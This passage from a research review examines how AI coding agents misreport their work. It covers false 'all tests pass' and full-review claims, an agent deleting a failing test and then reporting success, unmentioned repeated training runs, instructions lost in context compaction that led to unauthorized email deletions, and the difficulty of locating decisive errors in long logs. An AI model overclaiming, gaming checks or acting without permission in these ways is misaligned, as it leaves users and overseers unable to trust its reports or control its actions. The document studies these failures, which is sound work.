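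The ceiling doesn't push the index above zero, so the positive values at high divergence are better evidence of smoothing. Those values could still be partly an artifact of how action types were assigned, because the researchers used wording to classify plans and reports but tool names to classify the log. If the rules misclassified "fix the login bug" in a plan, they would probably misclassify "fixed the login bug" in the report in the same way. The plan and report would then match each other and differ from the log, which would raise both divergence and repair. The study therefore makes smoothing plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

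The repair index would also miss the error in the database migration. That agent planned to inspect the old database, copy the customers and verify the copy, and it did all three in order. Divergence is therefore zero, so the repair index can't be positive, even if the report omits the 10,000 lost customers. The index can detect that an agent skipped a kind of action or replaced it with another, but not that an action had the wrong result.

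### Claims that the log does not support

The agent that reported "All tests pass" without running a test had run only text searches. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code. It had read and edited files and checked which ones had changed, but its log contained no push. A third claimed to have opened a pull request, a formal proposal to change the code, when it had only inspected existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found figures, such as "added 62 new tests", that the log could not confirm.

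The researchers could not reliably count unsupported claims. When their matching rules failed, a model decided whether the log supported a claim. In one check on 99 claims, the model and a human coder agreed only 56% of the time (a kappa of 0.185). The model judged 67% of the claims supported, while the human judged 36% supported. The model accepted 37 claims that the human rejected and rejected only seven that the human accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, though the model's leniency suggests that the true share is higher.

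Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used human annotators instead. They sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 reports of work. One researcher compared the claims with the earlier conversation and tool results, and another verified the judgments. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 of these had three or more such claims.

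To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims in agents' reports that the agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. The agents had often done real work and run real checks. One reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version. Another was changing a database so that new, rebuilt and recovered tables would have the same indexes. Two tests passed and it reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes for tables that already had a certain kind of key. As in the migration example, the passing checks didn't cover the case that failed.

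Correcting a challenged report took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, including many from SWE-chat, for places where developers objected to what an agent had done. It found 16,118 such episodes, 22.6% of which involved an inaccurate self-report. That figure is a share of complaints, not of all agent reports, and it leaves out errors that no developer noticed, which are the most dangerous ones for someone who reads only the summary.

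Complaints per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share of complaints about inaccurate self-reports grew. Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately and found no statistically significant growth in either group. Command-line agents had more of these complaints and became more common over the period, which may explain part of the increase.

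*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 sessions, some of them also from SWE-chat. The 37% figure is much higher, probably mostly because it covers any false or unsupported claim, including a miscounted to-do list.

### Reports of unfinished work

Real sessions rarely come with a precise standard for what the agent should have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, created one by asking agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs. They used the tool results to determine which files the agent had opened, and were deliberately lenient, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared. A separate model then judged what the agent had told the user about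 how much of the set it had reviewed.

The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, which covered 12 models and five tasks. The table shows four of the models, and its last three columns give percentages of incomplete runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
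| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% ended with a misleading report. The instructions asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review, so brevity is a poor excuse. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

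The false claims also hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but they had told the user that their review was incomplete.

These rates may not be typical of all agent work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

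Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, tested what small open models report when they can't complete a task, such as when a required file is unreadable. With a neutral prompt, Gemma3-12B falsely reported or implied success in 57.9% of usable runs and Qwen3-8B in 73.6%. A prompt urging the agent not to give up raised Qwen's rate to 80.9% and left Gemma's unchanged. Asking the agent to report failures and limitations lowered the rates to 37.7% and 33.1%.

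Agents can also mislead without making a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a longer, more open-ended test by Epoch AI, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better method for training language models. Both struggled, and both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 wrote during the work that these repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some results, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

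Both write-ups also described their methods at length, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the methods drew on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding a published method it had already learned, and didn't mention that method either. A reader who checked only whether each statement was true could easily miss these problems.

### Why agents write such reports

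The repair results are consistent with agents relying on their plans when they write reports, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say their data can't show why reports resemble plans. The task description could have the same effect. An agent that was told to read every file and falsely claims it did is repeating its assignment, whatever its plan was. In over a quarter of the inaccurate self-reports that Tang and colleagues identified, the agent reported meeting a condition set by the developer despite visible evidence that it hadn't. Plans usually restate the task, so ordinary sessions can't separate the two influences. An experiment could separate them by replacing the plan in a finished log, keeping every action the same, and asking for a new report.

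Training may also reward reports that sound successful. If the people or models grading an agent's work see a convincing final message but don't check the work, a false claim of completion can score better than an honest admission that the task is unfinished. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation. They also suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that agents nearly always finished them, and so never learned the difference between finishing a task and saying they had.

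Their experiment didn't test either idea, but they cite some supporting evidence. OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still wrote misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Either the correction was too narrow or something else also contributes to misleading reports.

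Lost context seems a weaker explanation for these results. The files for each review task fit within every model's context window. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all their episodes to an agent losing track of earlier context. In Xu and colleagues' study, agents often corrected themselves when a monitor prompted them to review what they had done. When Gemma had also been given the prompt against giving up, the monitor's prompt cut its rate of false success from 57.9% to 18.4%. The information must often have been available to the agents, although a prompt that simply made them more pessimistic would also lower the rate on impossible tasks.

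None of this rules out lost context in longer runs, since 300 tool calls give a model many more chances to overlook something.

Some agents are probably just mistaken. The agent that reported a healthy deployment had seen a successful health check and may not have noticed which version the check tested. The migration agent may also have been mistaken, since every check it ran passed. If it never realized that the join had dropped customers, its report could be sincere and still mislead the manager.

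However, mistaken belief can't explain every case. Fable 5 had written down why it was repeating its training runs. Zhang describes an agent that noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then reported the tests as converted. The note was only a few sentences back in the agent's own text, so lost context is unlikely too. But omitting a known fact doesn't prove an intent to deceive, and Owen and Bye say it is unclear whether the behavior they saw was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

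The available data can't show how common each cause is. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48% of inaccurate self-reports. Their method may have made this harder because it cut the middle out of long agent messages and, in very long sessions, kept only 500 characters per turn. Even with a complete log, the sentence "All tests pass" could come from following the plan, trying to please the user or misreading a result.

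### Whether a separate summarizer does better

A user can ask a separate model, which didn't write the plan or do the work, to look for problems. That model may still repeat the agent's version of events, because a full log usually contains the agent's plan and every message in which the agent declared a step finished. It may also have learned the same preference for tidy, successful endings.

The closest evidence comes from models that check reports. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the log that preceded it and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 59.7% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. When the researchers added instructions based on the kinds of error they had already identified, it flagged 87.0% and raised fewer false alarms. A separate model can therefore catch many reporting errors, but this one had specific claims to check.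 A summarizer has to decide what to mention, and omissions are harder to notice than false statements.

Giving such a checker more of the log doesn't always help. Xu and colleagues had two older models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, judge whether agents' final answers were faithful. For runs by Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek's F1 rose from 0.65 with no log to 0.77 with the last 30% of the log, and stayed at 0.77 with the full log. For runs by Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o-mini's F1 fell from 0.70 with no log to 0.62 with the full log. The researchers suspect that irrelevant steps distracted it. The useful evidence in their tasks was probably near the end of the log, and reading only the end would not help catch an error like the join at call 140.

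Delegation offers another partial comparison, because the main agent then reports on other agents' work. Smyth and colleagues required delegation in some runs and prohibited it in others. Requiring it led to more complete reviews, but depending on the model, 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete had misleading reports. The main agent still had the original task to finish and may have seen only the other agents' own accounts, so this isn't a fair test of an independent summarizer.

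None of these studies compared an agent's own report with a separate model's summary of the same log, so it is unclear whether a separate summarizer would smooth the account less. SWE-chat has the logs and self-reports needed for this comparison, and annotators could check both texts claim by claim, as Yang and colleagues did. They would also need a list of the important events in each log, because otherwise a summarizer could score well by making only a few safe claims.

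## Whether models can find the decisive error in a long run

A summary can explain why a run failed only if the summarizer can identify the step that caused the failure. Researchers test this by giving a model the log of a failed run and asking which step contains the decisive error. When the log is long, even strong models usually name the wrong step.

### What counts as the decisive error

Most mistakes in a failed run don't cause the failure. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), Qi, Yin and colleagues had annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed runs, which averaged 7.6 mistakes each. Of the non-decisive mistakes, agents later repaired 62%, and another 7% remained but had no effect. The other 31% lasted until the end, so even an unrepaired mistake need not be the decisive one.

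The decisive error in a failed run is commonly defined as the earliest step whose correction, with everything before it unchanged, would have made the run succeed. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) corrected the marked step in 30 of the 102 coding runs they had labeled and restarted the agent from there. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, but it doesn't rule out that an earlier correction would also have worked.

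In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition but don't restart the agent. They look for the earliest recorded step that introduces an error which contributes to the failure and which no later step repairs. Steps that only carry out, pass on or reveal an existing error don't count, nor do checks that fail to catch it.

One of their cases, a travel-planning run of 223 steps, shows why these distinctions matter. A team of agents had to plan a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At step 72, a search returned nightly accommodation prices without labeling them as such. The lodging agent introduced the error in steps 73 to 77 by recording those prices as totals for two nights.

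The error then spread through the rest of the run. The lodging agent recommended a $317 property at step 83, the planner divided the money that seemed to be left, and a checking agent approved the budget. Near the end, a manager agent corrected a $100 mistake in the food and activities budget but kept the $317.

The log contains no obvious symptom. The final itinerary lists the property without a price, so a reader has to work out that two nights cost $634 and that adding $596 for flights brings the total to $1,230 before food. The join in the migration log also produces no obvious symptom, because the later steps build on the error and look normal.

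Even in this case, the label is debatable. The annotation marks step 73, where the agent misread the price of a property it later rejected, but the wrong price for the property it chose does not appear until step 74. The official evaluation had also failed the plan for other reasons, without running its budget check.

### Scores on long runs

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a terminal, planned trips, handled service requests or operated websites. The logs average 156 steps, and a median of 48 steps follow the decisive error. In 28% of the logs, more than 100 steps follow it. The average log has about 182,000 characters, or perhaps 45,000 tokens, which is less than a sixth of the length of the migration log.

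The paper compares five existing methods with a new one, RCTA. In the three simplest, a model reads the whole log at once, reads it step by step, or repeatedly chooses which half contains the error. ECHO combines several levels of context with a vote among several analyses, and FALAT traces how decisions, messages and tool results depend on one another. RCTA retrieves likely steps from the log before judging them. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step with the error, first on all 1,140 runs and then on a subset of 200.

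| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, subset | GPT-5.6 Sol, subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 7.6% | 7.5% | 17.0% |
| Step by step | 5.3% | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| Repeated halving | 3.4% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 13.0% | 18.5% |
| FALAT | 2.8% | 2.5% | 14.0% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 27.0% | 30.0% |

A random guess in a 156-step log would be right less than 1% of the time, so all of these methods extract some information. But the best existing method found the exact step in only 13.2% of the runs, and RCTA found it in 24.1%. The first two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the subset has 40 runs from each of the five sources, whereas travel planning makes up 60% of the full set.

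Using GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled the accuracy of reading the whole log at once, but improved RCTA's by only three points. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better. Small differences in the table mean little, because results vary between runs. When Zhang and colleagues ran RCTA three times on the same 30 logs, it scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%, and any two runs named the same step only 50–57% of the time. They also tested all six methods with each of four models, and for 56 of the 200 logs, none of the 24 combinations found the right step.

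Much of the difficulty is in recognizing the decisive error rather than retrieving it. In a separate test on the subset, the excerpts that RCTA gave the model included the decisive step for 63% of the logs, but the model's final answer was right for only 28%. This gap is consistent with recent models' near-perfect scores at finding known facts in long inputs, since those tests specify what to look for.

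Models do better on Who&When, a widely used 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs with a median length of ten steps. With the same DeepSeek model, the five existing methods scored 30–36% there, and RCTA scored 42%. The two collections also differ in their tasks and in how the agents work together, so length may explain only part of the gap.

### How far people agree

Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labeled the LongRCA runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. When two of them labeled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of 310 pairs. In 38.1% of the pairs, which is most of the disagreements, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts reviewed the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 runs because their labels were still ambiguous, invalid or poorly supported.

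This makes 100% an unrealistic standard. A model as good as a typical annotator would match another annotator's label about 40% of the time, and RCTA's 24.1% looks considerably better against that figure than against 100%. The comparison is rough because the final labels were reviewed, so a careful reader might match them more than 40% of the time.

Disagreement between annotators does not explain why some methods beat others. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly rescored the methods on the 294 runs with more than one annotation, choosing one annotator's label at random for each run. RCTA came first in all 10,000 repetitions. It averaged 23.5% and ECHO averaged 17.6%, close to the 21.8% and 17.0% they scored with the final labels.

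A subtler problem is that the annotators used AI-written summaries to navigate the logs. The summaries contained no judgments about causes, and every label needed evidence from the original log. But annotators can't cite a step they never opened, so an omission in a summary could have affected the label.

Annotators agreed more on shorter runs and on runs with a single clear fault. Qi and colleagues had three annotators label each of 486 runs. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. Wang and colleagues kept only coding runs with exactly one failing test. On these runs, which averaged 52 steps, their two annotators scored 0.78 on a similar measure of agreement. Their labels are probably more reliable than LongRCA's, but their runs are less typical of agent failures.

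### Longer runs and more possible causes

Accuracy usually falls as runs get longer. When Qi and colleagues gave models the whole log and asked for the decisive step, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it in 52.5% of the customer-service runs but only 17.4% of the much longer coding runs. GPT-5.4 fell from 41.5% to 10.5%. Across all their test collections, the accuracy of existing methods fell from 35–50% on the shortest logs to below 15% on the longest.

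The researchers' own method, TRAJDEBUG, stayed above 20% accuracy even on the longest logs. It first finds mistakes that it can support with quotations from the log. Then it tracks whether the agent repaired each mistake and whether the mistake affected the outcome, and chooses the decisive error from those that still matter. On the coding runs, accuracy fell from 24.4% to 16.3% when the researchers removed the tracking.

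That drop is only about seven runs out of 86, but it supports a plausible explanation for the effect of length. Qi and colleagues found that longer runs contain more mistakes, which gives a model more wrong answers to choose from.

In LongRCA, accuracy also falls steeply at first as runs get longer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading the whole log at once, found the exact step in 21.4% of runs with at most 63 steps, 6.2% of runs with 64 to 129, and 1–3% of longer runs. RCTA fell from 34.8% to 18.5% between the first two groups, then stayed between 18% and 24%. The types of task also change with run length, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

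Wang and colleagues' tool, TrajAudit, was not obviously less accurate on the longer coding runs they studied. It found the exact step in 46.7% of runs with 53 to 70 steps and 55.0% of longer ones. Like RCTA and TRAJDEBUG, TrajAudit narrows down the evidence before making its final choice. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) organized the log into a tree of the agent's changes and added a procedure for searching it. Three models' F1 scores for identifying error-related steps rose from 16–19% with ordinary logs to 46–48% with the tree and search procedure.

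### Errors near the start of a run

Wang and colleagues found that TrajAudit was better at locating decisive errors in the middle of a run than near the start, whereas the U-shape from retrieval tests would imply the most trouble in the middle. With the five models they tried, it located 19–26% of the decisive errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run and 54–57% of those between 35% and 65% of the way through. They give no figure for errors near the end.

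Their explanation is that an early error can leave no visible change in the log from correct to incorrect work. An agent may misread the task or settle on a bad plan before changing any code, and everything it does afterwards follows from that decision. An error in the middle usually comes after some correct steps, which the model can compare it with.

The early errors differed from the middle ones, so this result isn't evidence of position bias. A model could use the opening of the log well and still miss that the agent had misunderstood the task. The result also doesn't rule out that models use the middle of the log poorly, because easier errors there could hide the weakness.

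If TrajAudit tends to name steps in the middle, it will be right more often when the error is there. Accuracy at each true position can't distinguish this tendency from better diagnosis of errors there.

TrajAudit placed the decisive error too late in 81% of its wrong answers, by an average of 14.5 steps. Chance explains part of this. If the error is a fifth of the way through a run, 80% of the steps come after it, so a random wrong guess would also be too late about 80% of the time. TrajAudit had the most trouble with early errors, so the 81% figure alone is weak evidence that it favors late steps.

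The content of the wrong answers is better evidence. Wang and colleagues found that TrajAudit often chose the step where a flawed plan first showed in the agent's actions, or where an error's effects were most obvious. This is a form of salience bias because the model picks a conspicuous consequence over its less noticeable cause.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from Who&When in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. The agent then made several failed attempts to recover, which can look more suspicious than the original click. The paper calls this problem "downstream contamination".

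One correction scores how suspicious each step looks, uses a model's attention weights to estimate which earlier steps it depended on, and passes part of its score back to them. On the shorter Who&When runs, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%, while simply favoring earlier steps raised it to at most 40.7%, so the correction seems to need information about which steps depend on which. But those runs have at most ten steps, and on the longer Who&When runs the gain was only about one point.

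In LongRCA, an error's distance from the end of the log has no consistent effect on how often it is found, and position alone doesn't easily explain the differences between tasks. On the web tasks, reading the whole log at once found 28.6% of the errors closest to the end and 4.5% of those furthest from it. On the travel tasks, RCTA did slightly better when the error was further from the end (21.4%, compared with 16.3% for the closest errors). On the service tasks, all six methods did best at intermediate distances.

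The join at call 140 is in the region where TrajAudit did best, and it follows correct work. But the steps after it don't look wrong, and in that respect it is more like the lodging error or an early misunderstanding than a typical error in the middle.

### Guessing from position alone

A method can score well at locating errors without reading the log if the labeled errors tend to be in the same place. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested the rule "always name the last step" on failed runs of customer-service agents. The rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs, and GPT-4o, which read the runs, did worse on all three.

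The rule did so well mainly because of how Naagarajan and Streif assigned the labels. They replayed the agents' actions to find the first one that put the goal out of reach. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 11.1% had such an action. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human, and the researchers labeled the point where it gave up, which is normally at or near the end. Some runs were also extremely short. In one of the three sets, 14 of the 34 failed runs had only one step, so the rule was bound to pick the right step.

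Guessing by position fell to near-chance accuracy on failures where the replay did find a decisive action. The migration run might have no decisive error by this strict test, because the agent could have rebuilt the table at any time while the old database still existed.

GPT-4o usually named an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up, and the early cause may be more useful to someone reading a summary. When the researchers explained their labeling rule to another model, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Much of its apparent failure therefore came from using a different rule for what to label. If benchmarks have different labeling rules, a model can seem to answer too early on one and too late on another without any change in how it reads the logs.

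Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on position alone:

gain = (accuracy of the method) − (accuracy of the best position-only rule)

Each position-only rule selects the same step in every run, either the first, the middle or the last. The best rule is chosen on half of the runs and its accuracy is measured on the other half, to avoid giving it an unfair advantage.

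This correction changes how some Who&When results look. The benchmark has 126 short runs by automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 longer runs by a hand-built team. On the longer runs, the best method in the original study scored 8.6%, below the 12.1% from always naming the last step. On the shorter runs, a later method, RAFFLES, reached 51.6%, compared with 15.9% from always naming the first step, so it does more than guess from position.

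The objection is weaker for long runs. On a set of 120 coding runs, the best position-only rule was right 5% of the time. In LongRCA, at least two steps follow the decisive error in every coding, terminal and web run, so always naming the last step would score zero on those 347 runs. Other simple rules could still do better than a random guess, and a fair comparison would include them.

### Explaining the cause in a summary

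Most summaries don't need to name the exact step where the error occurred. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read whole logs at once in Wang and colleagues' study, it named the exact step in 24.5% of the runs, but it was within three steps in 52.0% and explained the cause correctly in 42.4%. The same model judged the explanations, though in a sample its judgments agreed with human reviewers' 93% of the time. A summary that explains the missing customers but cites call 141 would still keep the manager from erasing the old database.

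In another way, the tests are easier than writing a summary, because the model is told that the run failed. TrajAudit also receives the failing test and its error message, which it uses to make a preliminary diagnosis. Without that diagnosis, its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.3%. The model that summarizes the migration has no failing test, only a series of checks that passed.

Recognizing that a run failed can be difficult. Naagarajan and Streif used Mistral-Small-24B to judge whether customer-service runs had failed, and it classified 99% of them as failures, including nearly all the successful ones. Its confidence didn't separate failures from successes either, scoring 0.43 where 0.5 is chance. They tested one fairly small model with one prompt, and success depended on the final state of a database that the model couldn't inspect. The migration log, by contrast, contains the evidence of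 failure in its two customer counts.

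## What is lost when an agent summarizes its own history during the run

In the tests on finding decisive errors, the model had the complete log. An agent that reports on its own long run often has much less, because compaction has replaced most of its history with a summary, perhaps several times. Compaction lets the agent keep working but limits what it can report about the run afterwards.

### How compaction works

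The program running the agent counts the tokens in the agent's context and starts compaction when they pass a threshold, usually 90–95% of the window (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). It then has a model, normally the agent's own, summarize the history. In their experiments, Salle and colleagues prompted the model to cover what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what it needs to do next, important decisions, and any user constraints that should persist.

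Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe the procedure in symbols. At compaction number t, the context contains the fixed instructions P, the previous summary M(t−1), the steps H(t) taken since then, and the most recent interaction R(t). The model writes a new summary M(t), and the agent continues from

P + M(t) + R(t)

where the plus signs mean that one text follows another. The instructions and the latest interaction stay word for word, while the old summary and the steps in H(t) leave the context.

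Designs differ in how much of the original history they keep. *CompactionRL* (2026) keeps the last few turns. The baseline method that Salle and colleagues tested keeps no recent turns, and even the user's original request survives only if the summary restates it.

The next compaction starts from M(t), so it summarizes a summary. In these experiments, with a threshold of 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 compacted an average of 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex an average of 28 times. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make it less accurate.

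Agents often store the full log as well, but they don't reread it at every step. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take more than 26 minutes.

### Why the final report favors the last stretch

Suppose the migration agent compacts its context at 150,000 tokens, keeps its last five calls word for word, and condenses everything else into 2,000 tokens. Its instructions are short enough to leave out of the count. The first compaction comes at call 150 and leaves a context of 7,000 tokens. The context fills again after another 143 calls, so the second compaction comes at call 293.

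When the agent writes its report after call 300, it has calls 289 to 300 in full and a 2,000-token summary of the first 288. Each of the last 12 calls gets about 1,000 tokens, and each earlier call gets about 7. Even a model that weighted every token equally would draw mostly on the last 12 calls, because they make up 86% of the text. Any recency bias in the model's attention would make it rely on them even more.

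The size of the imbalance depends on when the run ends. If the agent had finished at call 292, it would have had 147 calls in full, but still not call 140.

At the first compaction, call 140 is near the end of the history and the agent has just built the table, so the summary might include "Built the new customer table (490,000 rows). Next: validate it." To continue, the agent needs to know that the table exists. It doesn't need the details of the join or the count of 500,000 from call 12 unless it already suspects a problem.

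At the second compaction, the model reads that line followed by well over a hundred calls of routine work and passing checks. It could easily shorten the line to "Customer table migrated and validated". The agent can then repeat this in its report in good faith, because nothing left in its context contradicts it. A more careful model might have kept both counts, but it would have had to keep them at both compactions.

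*CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids summaries of summaries by discarding everything from before the previous compaction. This leaves more of the recent history in its original words. But the second compaction would remove call 140 entirely, unless the agent had mentioned it again in the meantime.

### What no later step can recover

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give a simple argument for the limits of compaction. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Because a summary discards information, two different histories can have the same one:

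C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

An agent that has only the summary can't tell which history it came from, however well it reasons.

Suppose the summary is "Customer table migrated and validated, 490,000 rows". This could describe a run in which the old database had 500,000 customers and the join dropped 10,000, or one in which it had 490,000 and the join dropped none. To find out which is true, the agent has to return to the stored log or recount the customers in the old database before the manager erases it.

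Tirmazi and colleagues proved that compaction is equivalent to a known problem in communication theory, in which one person sends a single message and another uses it to answer a question the sender hasn't seen. The shortest summary that lets an agent answer a given set of questions is as long as the shortest message that would let the receiver answer them.

Some questions require a summary to keep almost everything. Suppose an agent has recorded which software packages a project uses, and must later say whether any of them appear on an arbitrary list of unsafe packages. To answer correctly for every possible list, its summary must in effect contain the full record. Later compactions can't help, because they can only discard more information.

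The migration is a much easier case, since "500,000 customers before, 490,000 after" takes only a few tokens. The agent needs to record those counts in its summary before anyone asks about them.

Access to the source helps a great deal when the agent knows what to look for. In an experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent read a long document containing twelve facts and compacted its notes along the way. At the end, it recalled 33–56% of the facts from summaries alone and about 95% when it could retrieve text from the source.

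Access to the full history may not help an agent that has no specific question to answer. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary, but scores did not improve on any of their three benchmarks. The migration agent could have such a file and never open it, because it has no reason to think customers are missing.

### Facts and rules that drop out

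Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, tracked ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, through a long code audit by Claude Haiku 4.5. All ten were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries in the run, including the first. The other two contained all ten and came just after a file search happened to bring the facts back into the context.

In a pilot run, the agent wrote in one summary that it had kept all ten facts, but the summary contained none of them. In another run, the agent lost track of the work, invented a "Phase 52" of a sixteen-phase audit, and repeated the mistake in later summaries. Saha used a small model and only one main run per condition. The audit also didn't use the facts until its final report, so leaving them out was partly reasonable, though falsely claiming to have kept them is harder to justify.

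Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on reproducing research, rebuilding software and training small language models. Raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research tasks when compaction happened early, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

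The summaries still lost some of the rules. In the software tasks, three rules required agents to write an original program, not copy the existing one and not use the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The GPT models also summarized their history more often, so they probably wrote most of the late summaries, which would explain part of the rise in omissions.

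Some agents in these tasks did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real SWE-chat sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

When a summary drops a user's instruction, the agent may do what the instruction prohibited. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated it after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions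 fell to 13, so the loss of the instruction explains much, but not all, of the problem.

The same researchers built CONPACT, a set of tests that inserts such instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods they tried kept an average of 17% of the instructions, far below the 81% in the SWE-chat sessions. Perhaps this is because CONPACT used mostly small open models and put its instructions into unrelated conversations. But the unrelated conversations can't fully explain the gap, since no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that occurred naturally in coding runs.

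Most of the methods in CONPACT kept an instruction more often when it came near the end of the history, with no U-shape. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the request for a summary, which comes right after the history. The pattern did not hold for runs by tool-using agents, which most resemble the migration log, so being near the end of the first stretch may help call 140 less than the overall results suggest.

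### Statements that the history does not support

Compaction can also add things that never happened. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from agent software, and 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. The summary then mixes what the agent observed with the summarizer's suggestions about what should follow, and the agent can't reliably tell them apart later.

Min and Chen checked 26,881 entries in summaries from one widely used program. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, had no source in the tool results or the previous summary, compared with 67.7% of open to-do items. Entries without a source may still be correct, since plans seldom have one, and the automatic checker tended to overstate the problem.

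Some summary entries misled the agent. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary shortened this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure was based on an entry in the summary. This proportion doesn't prove that the summaries caused the failures, because an agent working from a summary usually acts on something in it.

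A direct comparison is better evidence that compaction does harm. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history and 76.8% with summaries. Deleting the unsupported entries also made agents more reliable, raising the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 points across two benchmarks and two models.

False statements about permission are rarer. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open models synthetic office and coding tasks, each with a record of which actions needed approval. On new tasks, AI readers confirmed that 1.2% of one model's summaries contained an invented restriction and 0.1% contained an invented permission. For the other model, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. These are probably underestimates, because the readers saw only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. In one case, a person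 had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval.

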